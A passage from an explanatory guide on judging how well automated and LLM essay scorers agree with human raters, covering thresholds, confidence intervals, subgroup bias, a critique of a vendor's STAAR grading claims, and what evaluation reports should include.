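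A minimum of 0.70 for correlation is not the same standard as a minimum of 0.70 for PRMSE. If a model correlates with a human rater at 0.70, and two human raters also correlate at 0.70, the highest possible PRMSE is 0.70² / 0.70 = 0.70, so the two minimums coincide. If the two raters correlate at 0.86, as in the invented set, the same model's PRMSE is at most 0.70² / 0.86 = 0.57. A fixed minimum for correlation is therefore more lenient where the human scoring is better, though the limit on the drop partly offsets this.

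Two ETS case studies show that choosing a threshold still takes judgement. In the first, a high-stakes writing test averaged human and automated scores on two tasks, and ETS suggested a PRMSE threshold of 0.75. The engine in use reached 0.66 and its proposed replacement 0.76. The second test had lower stakes but a higher threshold, 0.80, for a closely related statistic. Its scoring model was hard to interpret and had no track record, so the case for using it depended more on agreement with human scores.

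Only one of that test's five writing tasks reached 0.80. In the same document, ETS says that two of the others, both at 0.67, raised no major concerns. It also advises everyone involved to agree on thresholds before seeing any results, which is good advice because thresholds are easy to relax afterward.

By ETS's reasoning, an LLM that scores essays without a human rater belongs near the top of the range, because nobody can inspect how it weighs an essay. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) call for more kinds of evidence for generative AI than for older scoring systems, including studies of whether its scores are reproducible over time.

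The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* argues that the thresholds may also allow too much inaccuracy from human raters as a test includes more written answers. It recommends controls before, during and after scoring.

### How Texas applied several rules at once

The Texas Education Agency's spring 2024 study covers about 9.7 million answers to reading and writing questions. The scoring engine was a trained system, not a general-purpose LLM, but the rules would work for either. For short answers, the engine had to meet three conditions:

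- exact agreement with the final human score no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people
- QWK no more than 0.10 below the human–human figure
- a standardised mean difference within 0.15.

The first rule came from a 2015 study for PARCC, a testing consortium of American states, and the other two from the 2012 paper.

Essay scoring had only two rules, a QWK of at least 0.70 and the same limit on the mean difference. Texas reports the sum of two raters' scores on each essay trait, and a human baseline for that sum would need a second pair of raters. The engine matched the summed scores exactly on 49% to 61% of essays, depending on the grade and trait, but neither rule covered exact agreement. QWK ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, well above the minimum.

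A two-point short-answer question for grade 10 shows why the exact-agreement rule was useful. Two people agreed on 84.1% of the answers.

| Answers compared | Number scored by engine and human | Engine's exact agreement minus the human–human figure |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from training | 1,919 | −7.1 points |
| Full random sample | 45,037 | −4.6 points |
| Girls | 21,782 | −3.5 points |
| Boys | 23,243 | −5.5 points |
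| Emergent bilingual pupils | 10,508 | −5.8 points |

The engine failed the rule on the held-back answers, although it passed on QWK and the mean difference. It passed all three on the full random sample, and the agency concluded that every question had met its criteria. But about a quarter of that sample had also been used to build the engine's final model, which may have inflated the result, so the held-back answers are the fairer test.

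As a further safeguard, the agency had people rescore the answers for which the engine estimated the lowest chance of matching a human score. On the essays flagged this way, the engine's QWK was only 0.38 to 0.76. The human score replaced the engine's on all of them, so the scores that the engine decided alone were probably better than the overall figures suggest.

### Ofqual's position

No level of agreement would be enough for an AI system to mark a GCSE or an A level alone, because Ofqual's rules don't allow AI as the sole marker. Ofqual's January 2026 working paper also says that agreement with human marks is by itself "insufficient for assuring validity". It asks for more evidence as the stakes rise and as the AI has more influence on the result. Ofqual is more encouraging about using AI to check human marking.

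Williamson points out that a model could ignore the second half of each essay and still agree well with human markers, if the first halves are usually about as good as the second halves. Ofqual requires marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in a pupil's answer, but if the model were opaque, nobody could tell without further investigation whether it had done this.

### How precise is the figure?

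If the test essays are a random sample of those the model will score, the approximate 95% margin around an exact-agreement rate is:

Margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / N]

Here p is the agreement rate as a proportion and N is the number of essays. For 40% agreement on 100 essays, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.096, or about ±10 points. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Halving the margin takes four times as many essays.

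Small differences between models can therefore mean very little. In the Cambridge results from Corsi and colleagues, GPT had 32.1% exact agreement and Gemini had 31.1%, a difference of one assignment out of 106.

The margin also affects whether a model clears a threshold. If a school adopted ACT's minimum of 60% exact agreement and tested a model on 100 essays, the model would have to match the human score on about 70 of them for the whole interval to be above 60%. With 1,000 essays, 63% would be enough. For the Texas question, the held-back result has a margin of about two points, so the true gap could still be just inside the 5.25-point limit.

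### Comparing two models on the same essays

Comparing two separate margins of error wastes information when both models have scored the same essays. Suppose an old prompt matches the human score on 50 of 100 essays and a new prompt matches on 60. Each margin is about ±10 points, so the intervals overlap. But if both prompts match on the same 49 essays, the new prompt has gained 11 matches and lost 1, which is unlikely to be luck.

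A paired bootstrap takes this into account. It works as follows:

1. Put each essay's human score and both model scores on one row.
2. Draw 100 rows at random, returning each row before the next draw, so that some essays appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate both agreement figures on the drawn rows and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the differences.
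5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest form a 95% interval.

The interval for the difference between the two prompts runs from about 4 to 17 points in favour of the new one. Treating the two results as independent samples would give about −4 to 24, so the old prompt could still be better. The method works equally well for QWK, correlation or average error, as long as each draw keeps the rows intact.

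If the same pupils wrote several essays each, the evaluator should resample pupils instead of essays in the bootstrap, because one pupil's essays tend to produce similar scoring errors. The bootstrap can't show how much an LLM's scores would vary on another run, so measuring that requires having the LLM score the essays again.

### Results by score level and student group

A satisfactory overall figure can hide failure at the ends of the scale, so an evaluator should calculate agreement and bias separately for each human score. The invented set has only five essays at each end, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Even if a model missed all five of the best essays, its true match rate on such essays could be close to 50%. An evaluator can deliberately collect more very weak and very strong essays, then reweight the overall figures to reflect the usual mix of scores.

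The usual check for student groups is the difference between the average model score and the average human score within each group, divided by the standard deviation for all students. ETS says limits of 0.10 or 0.15 are common, and advises calculating confidence intervals because many groups are small.

Suppose pupils at one school wrote the 50 invented essays with human scores of 1 to 3, and pupils at another wrote the 50 with scores of 4 to 6. The compressed scorer has no bias overall, but its standardised mean difference is +0.42 for the first school and −0.42 for the second. It still gives the same score to any two essays with the same human score. Whether it is unfair to the second school depends on whether fairness means equal average error in each group or giving equally good essays the same score.

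ETS describes both approaches. For the second, it warns that two essays with the same human score may not be equally good, because raters make mistakes. It suggests comparing essays with equal estimated true scores instead. Neither approach reveals a bias that the human raters and the model share.

In one ETS case study, two tasks had differences above 0.10 for a racial or ethnic group. ETS accepted the task with a difference of 0.12 because the group was small and a review of the question found no fairness problem. It dropped the task with a difference of 0.145 because the wording looked troublesome, the group was large and the task had performed badly in general. A simple pass/fail limit of 0.15 would have kept both tasks.

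On the grade 10 question in Texas, the engine agreed exactly with people less often than people agreed with each other in every group the agency checked, by 3.5 to 5.8 points. The 5.25-point limit happened to fall within that range, so the question broke the exact-agreement rule only for boys and emergent bilingual pupils. The main problem was how the engine scored the question across all groups.

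### Retesting after a change

Williamson notes that companies can update their models without warning, and that even a change meant to help can make things worse. Tate and colleagues found that lowering the temperature, which should make scores more consistent, made some models' scores more variable.

A school can keep a set of human-scored essays that nobody uses to write or adjust the prompt. Whenever the model, prompt or settings change, it can have the LLM score the set again and compare the old and new results with a paired bootstrap. It should also recheck the bias and the results at the pass mark, since a new version may match more human scores exactly and still put more pupils below the pass mark. If the provider doesn't announce updates, the school has to repeat the test on a schedule.

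A fixed set of essays becomes less useful as essay questions and pupils change. Texas dealt with this by having people score a random sample of about 10% of each year's answers. If agreement falls in such a sample, the cause may be the human raters rather than the model, because raters also become harsher or more lenient over time. Having the current raters rescore some of the old essays without seeing the original scores will show whether their standard has changed.

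## Checking and reporting an agreement claim

Schools often first see an agreement figure in an advertisement, without the score table behind it. In November 2026, CoGrader, an American company that makes an AI essay grader, announced results for a tool that marks practice work for STAAR, the Texas state tests. According to the announcement, published in EdTech Chronicle as *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), the tool came within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 responses and matched it exactly on 80.4%. CoGrader released a study at the same time, so schools can check the study or ask the company about anything the announcement leaves unclear.

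### How long is the scale?

The headline is about essays, but most of the responses weren't essays. CoGrader gave separate within-one figures of 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays, and these are enough to work out the mix. If s is the share of short answers:

99.7s + 96.0(1 − s) = 98.3

So s = 2.3 / 3.7 = 0.62, or about 1,100 of the 1,764 responses. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 65%. CoGrader's *AI STAAR SCR Grader* describes a short answer as one to three sentences.

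Texas scores short writing answers 0 or 1, and short answers in reading, science or social studies 0, 1 or 2, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). Giving every short answer a 1 would therefore produce 100% agreement within one point. This is slightly above CoGrader's 99.7%, which allows for about three answers where one score was 0 and the other was 2.

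### Trait scores or totals?

Texas raters score each essay from 0 to 3 for the development and organisation of ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions. CoGrader's *AI STAAR ECR Grader* shows teachers the two trait scores and a total out of 5. It matters a lot which of these the 96.0% refers to, but the announcement doesn't specify.

Suppose the official scores were spread evenly over each scale. A program that always gave a 1 would be within one point on every conventions score and on 75% of the ideas scores, since it would miss only the 3s, for an average of 87.5%. A program that gave every essay a total of 1 would be within one point on only 50% of the totals. Agreement of 96.0% is therefore much stronger evidence if it refers to totals than if it is an average over the separate scores.

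The trait comparison can be even easier on ordinary essays. In the Texas Education Agency's spring 2024 results, raters gave only about 4% of grade 3 essays a 3 for ideas, so always giving a 1 would have come within one point of the raters on about 96% of the essays. In grade 6, where 3s were more common, always giving a 1 would have come within one point on about 79%.

Gil Flores, CoGrader's founder, defended the one-point tolerance as the standard Texas uses for two human raters. Texas allows it only for essays, and two scores for a short answer must match exactly. The state applies the tolerance to each essay trait separately, not to the total as CoGrader's page says. Two raters who differ by a point on both traits can therefore be two points apart on the total and still meet the Texas rule. If CoGrader compared totals, it held its tool to a stricter standard than the state holds its raters.

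### What does the human figure refer to?

CoGrader compared its 80.4% exact agreement with 63% to 75% for two trained Texas raters. In the state's figures for spring 2024, human agreement depends on the type of score.

| Type of score | Scale | Two raters, exact agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short writing answers | 0–1 | 90–97% | 94% |
| Short reading answers | 0–2 | 68–84% | 76% |
| Essay traits | 0–2 and 0–3 | 60–74% | 67% |

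The range of 63% to 75% is plausible for essay traits and the harder short answers, but too low for answers scored 0 or 1. If CoGrader compared essays by trait and half of its short answers were scored 0 or 1, two raters would have matched on about 78% of the same mix of essays and short answers. If none of the short answers were scored that way, they would have matched on about 72%. The tool's lead would then be between 2 and 8 points, rather than the 5 to 17 the announcement implies. Comparing essays by total score would widen the lead, because two raters rarely match on the total unless they match on both traits.

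The announcement's headline uses within-one agreement, but the announcement gives no figure for within-one agreement between human raters. The state's report doesn't give one for these scores either, but its other statistics are enough for an estimate. For grade 3 ideas scores, the two raters had a QWK of 0.74 and each had a standard deviation of 0.85, with almost identical averages. Their average squared difference was therefore 0.26 × 2 × 0.85² = 0.376. They disagreed on 32.2% of essays, so if every disagreement had been one point, the average squared difference would have been 0.322. A two-point disagreement has a squared difference of 4 instead of 1, so the extra 0.054 implies that about 1.8% of the essays had one. Three-point disagreements were possible but probably very rare. Within-one agreement was therefore about 98%.

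The same calculation for the other grades and traits gives the middle column below. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the official essay scores were spread evenly.

| Within-one agreement | CoGrader | Two Texas raters, estimated | Always giving a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 99.7% | over 99% | 100% |
| Essays, if compared by trait | 96.0% | about 96% | 87.5% |
| Whole sample | 98.3% | about 98% | about 95% |

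Flores said a fair test was whether the tool agreed with a trained rater about as often as a second trained rater would. By this estimate, it did. But a program that ignored the responses would have agreed with the rater almost as often, within about three percentage points, so the tool's agreement rate is weak evidence of good marking.

The official scores also differ from a single rater's score because Texas educators meet to agree on them for the state's sample responses. CoGrader compared its tool with these consensus scores but quoted how often two individual raters matched each other. Perelman criticised a similar mismatch in the 2012 contest.

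Texas collects a better baseline. The Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest 2023–2024* explains that raters also score "validity responses", which already have an agreed score but look like any other response. The state checks how often each rater gives the agreed score. Those results, for the same types of question, would be the closest human equivalent of CoGrader's test.

### Clear cases or ordinary answers?

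CoGrader took its test responses from Texas's released scoring guides and rater-training materials, where the state uses chosen responses to teach people how to score. The anchor responses, which set the standard, "clearly exemplify each score point". The training materials also include some borderline responses, so the sample wasn't necessarily all easy, but it wasn't a random selection of pupils' work.

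In the 2024 results, agreement was lower on responses that were harder to score. Two human raters gave the same score to an average of 84.8% of randomly chosen short answers, but to only 78.9% of those that the state's scoring engine scored with the least confidence. The engine's exact agreement fell by about 15 points, and human raters' agreement on essay traits fell by about 12. A tool tested mainly on clear cases will probably do worse on a normal class set, but the announcement doesn't show how much worse.

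In Texas, most of the short answers first supplied for updating the scoring engine were ones on which two raters had agreed, which made human agreement look higher than it was. The state acknowledges this in its report and takes the human figures from the full random sample.

### Could the tool have seen the answers?

The tool uses the state's scoring guides as "in-context calibration material", which means the model receives them along with the response it has to score. Some of the test responses also came from released scoring guides. If a test response was also in the guides given to the model, the model received the official score for that response.

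Even a partial overlap could inflate the agreement rate. A tool that matched the official score on 70% of new responses would reach 80% if a third of the test responses were in its prompt and it copied their scores. The announcement doesn't show whether this happened. CoGrader could settle the question by stating that it removed each test response from the guides before scoring it.

Even with the test responses removed, the underlying model may have been trained on the guides, which are public. Testing on responses released after the model was built would avoid that. A school should also separately test the tool on questions its teachers have just written, because the model has no official examples of each score for those, whereas it can have them for old STAAR questions.

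### What the exact figure supports

The 80.4% is much better evidence than the 98.3%. If every response to a spring 2024 short-answer question had been given that question's most common score, the match with human raters would have been no more than about 65% on any question, and lower on most. If the test responses were new to the tool, it was clearly distinguishing better answers from worse ones. The sample is also large enough that random variation would normally move the 80.4% by only about two points either way.

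The overall 80.4% is less informative about essays, because it could come from about 90% on short answers and 65% on essays, or from about 80% on both. According to a caption in the announcement, the tool matched a human score "as much as 90.5% of the time", presumably its best result on some part of the sample. A teacher who wants help with essays needs the exact-agreement figure for essays.

The agreement figures also leave out the direction of the errors. About 18% of the responses were exactly one point out, and 1.7% were further out. If all those errors were in the same direction, the average score would be off by about 0.2 points. The state limits the mean difference to 0.15 standard deviations, which is only about 0.11 points on a typical two-point reading question. The errors may well cancel out, but we can't tell from the agreement figures.

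This matters because CoGrader also suggests that districts use practice scores to project their results in the state's accountability system. A small bias would make little difference to one pupil's draft, especially as teachers review each score, but averaging wouldn't remove it from a district's results. The published figures make the tool look promising for practice work, but they don't yet establish Flores's broader conclusion that it "matches the reliability of the state's own human rater pool".

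### Questions for vendors

Jill Barshay, who covered the 2023 ChatGPT study for The Hechinger Report, warned that companies can present accuracy rates in ways that make their graders seem better than they are. In her column, also published by FutureEd as *Can Artificial Intelligence Grade Student Essays?*, Tate advised asking vendors for both exact and within-one agreement rates.

CoGrader's announcement gives both, which many advertisements don't. Elsewhere, CoGrader has told teachers that modern essay graders agree with trained raters "about 80 to 95 percent of the time", without naming a measure. It cites The Hechinger Report, among other sources, but the ChatGPT figures reported there are close to that range only for within-one agreement.

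The STAAR example suggests some further questions:

- How many scores are on the scale, and how well would a program do by always giving the same one?
- What are the figures for essays alone, and for each trait?
- Who produced the human scores, and how often do two people agree on the same responses?
- How did you choose the test responses?
- Did the model see any of them, or their scores, before the test?
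- Are the errors mostly too high or too low, and what happens to the weakest and strongest essays?
- Which version of the model did you test, and will you repeat the test when it changes?
- Can we try it on essays that our own teachers have already scored?

### What a report should include

A vendor or researcher can answer several of these questions at once by publishing the full score table. NCES, the American government's education statistics agency, uses a table showing the number and percentage of responses in every cell to monitor the people who score its national assessments. The table has only 36 cells on a six-point scale, but readers can use it to recalculate exact and within-range agreement, any version of kappa, correlation, average error, bias and spread.

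Responses scored on different scales need separate tables. CoGrader would need at least one for the 0–1 answers, one for the 0–2 answers and one for each essay trait. Pooling the responses would inflate QWK, because differences between the scales would add to the spread of scores.

A minimum report would contain:

| Include | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Score table | Counts for every pair of human and model scores |
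| Scale and tolerance | The lowest and highest scores, the steps between them, and what "within range" means |
| Test essays | How many there were, who chose them and how, and whether the model could have seen them |
| Human reference score | One rater, an average or a consensus, with any rounding rule |
| Human–human baseline | The same measures for two independent raters on the same essays |
| Constant-scorer level | The best result possible from giving every essay the same score |
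| Agreement | Exact and within-range figures together, plus QWK |
| Bias and spread | The average signed difference and both standard deviations |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for each main figure |
| Model | Version, date, settings, full prompt and number of runs |

Testing organisations already publish much of this. ACT (2023) evaluates its scoring engine by comparing the engine's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other. The Texas report gives exact agreement, QWK, means, standard deviations and score distributions for every question, including the one on which its engine fell short. It doesn't include the score tables, so the within-one agreement of its human raters had to be estimated here.

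A report doesn't have to be long. For the compressed scorer from the invented set, with made-up details of the test, one paragraph and the score table would be enough:

> The compressed scorer (version 1.0, one run on 1 October 2026, full prompt attached) scored 100 randomly chosen essays on a scale of 1 to 6. None of the essays appeared in its prompt or training data. It matched one trained rater exactly on 60% of the essays (95% interval 50% to 70%) and came within one point on 90% (84% to 96%). A second rater, working independently, matched the first exactly on 60% and came within one point on 100%. Giving every essay a 4 would have matched the first rater exactly on 30% and come within one point on 75%. QWK was 0.59 (roughly 0.54 to 0.64) between the scorer and the first rater, compared with 0.86 between the two raters. The scorer and the first rater gave the same average score (bias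 0.00 points, interval −0.16 to 0.16), but the scorer's standard deviation was 0.50, compared with the rater's 1.20. The scorer gave only 3s and 4s, and it was two points off on all ten essays the first rater scored 1 or 6.
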